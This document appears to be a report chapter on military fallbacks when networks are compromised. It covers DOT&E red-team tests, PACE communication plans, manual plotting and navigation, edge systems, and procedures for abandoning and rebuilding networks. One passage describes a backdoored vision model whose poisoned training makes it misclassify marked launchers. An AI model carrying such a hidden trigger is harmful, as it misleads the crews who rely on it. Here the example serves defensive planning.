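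Requiring a second person to approve the order protects against a bribed or coerced officer, but it takes time. Ten more seconds would bring the well-connected crew in the table from 35 seconds to 45, which is still fast enough, but the crew with the relay has no time to spare. A middle option would let one officer stop one battery for two minutes and require a second officer, at another site, to approve a longer stop or one that covers more batteries. A traitor acting alone could still open a gap in one place for two minutes, which may be long enough for one missile to get through but not for a long raid. The crew would also see the order and could question it.

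Crews would probably insist on the right to break a hold-fire order when a missile is coming straight at them. The Patriot units in Iraq had a comparable right. They were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The battery shot down the Tornado under that rule, so a hold-fire order with the same exception would not have stopped the launch.

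## Fighting on without the network: test attacks and non-AI fallbacks

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was already using a fallback, a radio relay that kept it working but left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace. The Pentagon's test office (Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) has red teams attack US commands every year to test how well the commands cope with an intruder in their networks.

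### How the test attacks work

Congress ordered these tests in fiscal year 2003. DOT&E's account of its 2023 tests, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, describes how the office pays red teams to play the enemy in the large exercises in which a command rehearses a war. An exercise of one or two weeks leaves little time for stealth, so some teams start exploring the networks months earlier and hand the access they gain to the team that plays the enemy in the exercise. One campaign in 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams in several parts of the world.

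Red teams rarely do all the damage they could, because deleting a headquarters' map, for example, would spoil the exercise for everyone else training there. Instead, specialists work out how the intrusion would have affected the mission, and the organisers write that effect into the scenario. Staff who learn from the scenario that their supply database has failed can practise responding to the failure, but they don't practise noticing one that is hidden.

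DOT&E writes a classified report on each assessment and publishes only a general summary, without success rates. In 2023 the defences at the edge of the network were effective at most of the commands it assessed. Red teams that got past them generally succeeded, and this harmed the commands' missions.

They also caused critical disruptions with fairly simple radio attacks, in which the signal carries data that disrupts the receiving system. Such a signal can reach an aircraft's computers through an antenna even if they are kept off the internet. Jeff Jurgensen, a Pentagon spokesman, told DefenseScoop that these attacks are harder to carry out but become more attractive as the department secures its ground networks.

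The armed forces were moving classified data and critical missions to commercial clouds, but the companies' own infrastructure went untested because the department had too little access to assess it independently.

### The findings of 2024 and 2025

According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, red teams found it harder than before to get into many networks and stay there, and defenders stopped more of them before they reached their goals. But red teams that got inside still generally succeeded. Some networks had few sensors to detect an intruder, even in critical weapons systems. Many defenders also lacked the training to adjust their new tools to raise the right alarms.

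DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than 70 tests and related events and again found that red teams had more trouble gaining and keeping access. Defences have probably improved, but the red teams may also have become weaker. Over the several years to 2024, they lost many of their most experienced members, and they often lacked the time and tools of the advanced enemies they were imitating.

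Zero trust should limit what an intruder can do after getting in. DOT&E tested it on classified networks in 2024 and reported two failures. In one test, the protections failed because the network was poorly maintained. In the other, technical problems kept the data-protection software from working at all. DOT&E had not yet seen a complete implementation anywhere and expected one to take several years.

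In 2024 the department still wasn't running its own realistic tests of the clouds, although the defence act for 2023 required it to. A year later DOT&E warned that shared clouds concentrate the risks of several missions in one place. The reported breach of Cloud One is a good reason to take this warning seriously.

In 2025 DOT&E sent teams on nine missions to test the physical security of military sites. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that would let an intruder get into the networks.

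DOT&E has also studied attacks on the transponders that identify friendly aircraft. In 2023 it developed ways to safely reproduce the effects of these attacks on aircraft flying in exercises, and in 2024 it used them in a major exercise. It found some weaknesses that an attacker could reach by radio and others that an attacker could reach through computer networks. A power fault probably silenced the Tornado's transponder, but an attacker might be able to silence one on purpose.

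In all three years, DOT&E was still developing methods for attacking and assessing AI systems, so its test findings are mostly about the networks that AI runs on and include little about AI itself.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45.

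The team that runs the cyber tests did better than most teams. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, lists ten posts there before the order, five just after it and nine in January. The true loss may be larger, because the team-by-team figures from before the cut account for only 89 of the 126 posts.

Staff also told GAO's auditors that they had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they named electronic warfare as one of the fields where they lacked expertise. Losing that expertise matters more as radio attacks become more attractive.

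Hegseth's order also ended the office's contractor support. A non-profit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had managed the department's test data, so DOT&E's staff lost access to the central collection for about two months. DOT&E had depended on one supplier and apparently had no second copy of the data.

Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. He later argued that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce the risk in operations. This is a fair argument where soldiers would otherwise fight with worse equipment, but only if somebody finds the flaws soon after delivery. GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case where this had happened.

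Outsiders will find it harder to follow the results. Members of the two armed services committees complained in an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

### Four ways to ask for artillery

In 2024 DOT&E urged the armed forces to update and practise their PACE plans for every critical mission. A PACE plan lists four ways of doing the same task, in order of preference: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency.

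Suppose an observer on a ridge sees an enemy rocket launcher stop in a farmyard. The guns are 12 kilometres away, and the launcher will drive off in 15 minutes. The times and ranges in the table are invented.

| Step | Means | Request reaches the guns after | Range | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Shared data network | 10 seconds | Anywhere on the network | None |
| Alternate | Separate data radio, direct to the guns | 1 minute | 20 km, less behind hills | The photograph and the shared map |
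| Contingency | Voice radio | 3 minutes | 15 km, less behind hills | Some precision as well, if anyone mishears a number |
| Emergency | Field telephone | 3 minutes | The length of the wire | The same as for voice radio |
| Emergency | Motorcycle messenger | 24 minutes | Wherever there is a passable road | The observer's latest corrections |

On the primary network, the observer marks the launcher on a tablet and attaches a photograph. The gun crews, brigade headquarters and drone crews see the mark, and software can check whether friendly troops are nearby.

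The alternate radio might carry only 2,400 bits a second. At that rate a one-megabyte photograph takes nearly an hour to send, while a short text giving the launcher's position takes about a second. Most of the minute shown in the table is spent typing the message and waiting for a free channel. Headquarters doesn't see the request unless somebody passes it on, so two batteries may fire at the same launcher.

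With voice radio, the observer reads out the target's position and a gunner repeats it. An eight-digit grid reference gives the position to within ten metres and a six-digit one to within 100, so leaving out two digits to save time makes the shells less likely to hit. The gunners also have to check a paper map for friendly troops. Only one person can speak on a channel at a time, so if 60 requests come in during one hour and each takes three minutes, 40 will still be waiting when the hour ends.

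A field telephone is as quick as voice radio, but only if soldiers have already laid wire to that ridge. A motorcycle messenger at 30 kilometres an hour arrives nine minutes after the launcher has gone. The messenger can carry a sketch with more information than a voice message, so this method still suits fixed targets, such as a bridge or depot, and orders for the next day.

Such a plan gives little protection if its steps rely on the same equipment. If one server issues the keys for both data radios, an intruder in that server can disrupt both. Some military radios that jump between frequencies to avoid jamming take their time from GPS, so a long enough GPS outage may also affect the voice channel. Planners can look for these shared dependencies on paper, but switching off the server during an exercise is a better test.

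People usually move down the list because the current method has stopped working. If an intruder moves the launcher's mark by two kilometres, the primary network still delivers the request in ten seconds, so nobody has that reason to switch. A PACE plan for a compromised network therefore also needs rules for leaving a network that seems to work.

DOT&E found in 2024 that commands "seldom fully exercised" their PACE plans in the major exercises it supported. Its chapter on the 2025 tests doesn't mention these plans, so it is unclear whether commands now exercise them more fully.

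### Radio, wire, stars and paper

High-frequency radio can replace a satellite link over hundreds or thousands of kilometres by bouncing signals off an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Unlike Starlink, it has no supplier that can cut it off. But it carries little data, enough for a 50-word order but not for live drone video. The best frequency also changes between day and night, and a distant enemy can hear the signal and may be able to locate the transmitter.

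A field telephone connects two places by wire and needs only a battery, with a hand crank to ring the other end. It gives off almost no signal for an enemy to find. But shells and vehicles break the wire, and soldiers have to go out under fire to repair it. Ukrainian troops have used field telephones, some of them Soviet models, in the war with Russia, although their army also has Delta.

Ships can find their position from the stars when satellite signals are missing or false. A navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time and looks up the star's position in printed tables. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle shifts the result by about 1.9 kilometres, as does a clock error of four seconds at the equator. The method is accurate enough to cross an ocean or to notice that GPS is ten kilometres off, but not to aim a gun, and clouds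 can make it impossible. Partly because of concern about cyberattacks, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, about a decade after dropping it.

In air defence, people can plot tracks by hand. As the unidentified contact approaches the coast at 800 kilometres an hour, a radar operator reads out its position every minute, and a plotter marks it on a map with the time. The marks are about 13 kilometres apart, which gives the speed, and a ruler laid through them shows the aircraft's heading. From 300 kilometres out, it needs more than 22 minutes to reach the coast, which leaves time to send fighters.

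If each mark takes ten seconds, one plotter can follow six aircraft, updating each once a minute. A busy sector may have hundreds, so the commander would have to choose which ones to follow. The radar operators also need to read the positions from their own radar, because if they use the shared screen, they will copy the intruder's false track onto the paper map.

Axios reports that the soldiers at Fort Irwin kept whiteboard maps in 2026 because they were still learning to use their tablets. So the boards were not part of a drill against an attack, but they show that some soldiers could still keep a map by hand. Like the plotted tracks, such a map helps against a falsified picture only if its information comes from outside the network.

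There is little public evidence that armed forces practise these methods against an intruder. Ukraine's use of telephones shows that a simple method can work in a modern war, but not how quickly a headquarters could switch to it after losing its network.

### Computers that work when cut off

Edge systems, which are computers carried by the unit that uses them, are a fallback between the full network and the paper map. A tablet or a server in a vehicle keeps its own copy of the map, the messages and the software, so the unit can keep working when the link fails. Once the link returns, the computers exchange what they recorded during the outage.

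The copy goes out of date quickly. After half an hour, a launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its last marked position. A map can make this clear by showing the age of each mark and drawing a growing circle around it. If the map shows only the old point, it can mislead a gunner even when no intruder has tampered with it.

Reconnecting also needs care, because two units may have changed the same mark while they were offline. If the software keeps the newest entry, an intruder can set one tablet's clock ahead and overwrite the correct position. Showing both entries and letting a person choose is safer, although there may be hundreds of conflicts after a day offline. A server should also refuse entries from a unit suspected of being compromised, or reconnecting will spread the intruder's changes to everyone else.

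An AI model can also run on an edge system, which makes it a useful fallback when the connection is lost. For example, a vision model on a drone crew's laptop can keep searching video for vehicles after a supplier cuts off access to its cloud or a shell hits the relay station.

A copy of the model on a laptop is no fallback when the model itself is suspect. If someone has trained the model to classify any launcher marked with a white diamond as a lorry, the laptop copy will make the same mistake as the one in the cloud. Disconnecting can prolong the problem, because the crew won't receive the warning or the corrected model. They need a method that doesn't use the model, such as watching the video themselves, although they will search less ground that way.

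A fallback without AI can still use a computer. An older program with fixed rules could list every object above a certain size and leave the crew to identify each one. It would give many false alarms, but it couldn't have learned a secret rule from poisoned pictures. Someone could still have tampered with the program, so it needs its own protected copy.

### Leaving the network and returning to it

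Suppose a division's map shows two enemy launchers, but drone crews find only empty fields there. The launchers may have moved, or someone may have entered false positions. If the staff wait for proof, the guns may fire at a third false target, which could be a village, but abandoning the network at once may mean losing it over an ordinary mistake.

Written rules can make this choice easier. After one unexplained false mark, for example, gun crews might need voice confirmation for every target. After two such marks from different accounts within an hour, the division might stop using the network for artillery but keep it for supply. These steps are less disruptive than switching everything off, so an officer is more likely to take them in time.

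A battery commander should be able to stop trusting the map for the battery's own guns without permission, because waiting for it may be dangerous. Only the division's commander or a named deputy should order the whole division off the network, since leaving it slows every unit. Network staff can advise and can isolate a server in an emergency. But if they could order the division off the network on their own, one bribed administrator could do so on the morning of an attack.

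The order has to arrive by another route because an intruder can delete it from the network or send a false one. The commander could give it by voice radio with a code from a printed list, and each unit could answer with its own code. The staff then call any units that have not answered. They should assume that the intruder can read any discussion of the problem on the old network.

DOT&E found in 2025 that commands often had gaps in how they reported and responded to intrusions, including how ships reported incidents, the reporting channels for highly classified networks, and how the armed forces sent specialist teams to help. Preparation seems to make a difference, though. Navy ships reported more of the red teams' attacks in 2025, and DOT&E credits a defence team on board and the responses that team had planned and handed out in advance.

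After leaving the network, technicians first preserve copies of the affected computers for investigators, then rebuild. Last night's backup may be compromised too, because the intruder may have been inside for months, as the red teams were in 2023. The software should therefore come from original, signed files that the division keeps offline. The data has to come from backups, since nobody else has it, so staff need to check it against the log and reports from outside the network.

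Technicians also have to replace every password and key, including the administrators'. They should do this from clean computers, because an intruder can copy new passwords entered on a computer they still control. If the division has 600 computers and technicians can rebuild 40 a day, rebuilding them all takes 15 days. The 60 computers that artillery and air defence need most could be ready in a day and a half, provided they don't connect to the other 540.

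The staff could run the rebuilt network alongside the paper map for two days and compare them. A red team should try to get back in by the intruder's route and with the old passwords. DOT&E already runs cooperative events in which red teams find weaknesses and defenders fix them almost immediately, and the same method would suit a rebuilt network. A commander who did not lead the repair could then decide whether to use the network again, since the people who repaired it may be too eager to call it fixed.

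Returning to normal operation can take longer than expected. After the reported breach of Cloud One, staff could not update the applications already on the platform. Commanders who isolate a system therefore need to know how long they can manage without it, as well as how fast they can disconnect it.

### Speed and forgotten skills

Manual methods are too slow for some tasks in modern war. A Patriot crew with one minute to act can't plot a missile on paper, and an air-defence sector with hundreds of aircraft can't track them all by hand. In these cases the fallback has to be another automatic system, with its own radar and simpler software, and people can only limit what it may fire at.

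Other tasks leave more time. A planner choosing a fixed target for tomorrow can ask someone to check the photographs, and a ship's captain can spend ten minutes working out the ship's position from the stars. A slow method may also be fast enough for the most important part of a job. The voice channel handles only 20 of the 60 artillery requests in an hour, but if the gunners choose well, those may be the 20 most important requests.

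Staff numbers strengthen the objection. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Without Maven, they would do only about one per cent of that work, if each worked as fast as a member of the old cell. An armed force that wants a real fallback therefore has to keep more people or decide beforehand which few targets the 20 would still handle.

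Skills also fade without practice. Someone who learned to plot tracks five years ago will be slow and make mistakes, and a new officer may never have learned. But practice competes with the other training in an exercise. DOT&E wrote in 2024 that exercise leaders more often than not decided that unrestricted red-team attacks would disrupt too much of that training. In 2025 commands still mostly allowed red teams only limited effects.

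Their caution is understandable, since a large exercise is expensive and a headquarters that goes through it without a network learns little about using one. But a two-hour drill without the network would take up less than one per cent of a ten-day exercise. DOT&E also recommends rehearsing more severe attacks on separate test networks, where a red team can cause real damage without disrupting other training.

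The drill should come without warning and start with a false picture instead of a blank screen. Observers could time how long the staff take to become suspicious and to reach every unit by another route, and count the artillery requests that go unanswered. If the staff need three hours to notice the false picture, faster plotting would not have helped them much.
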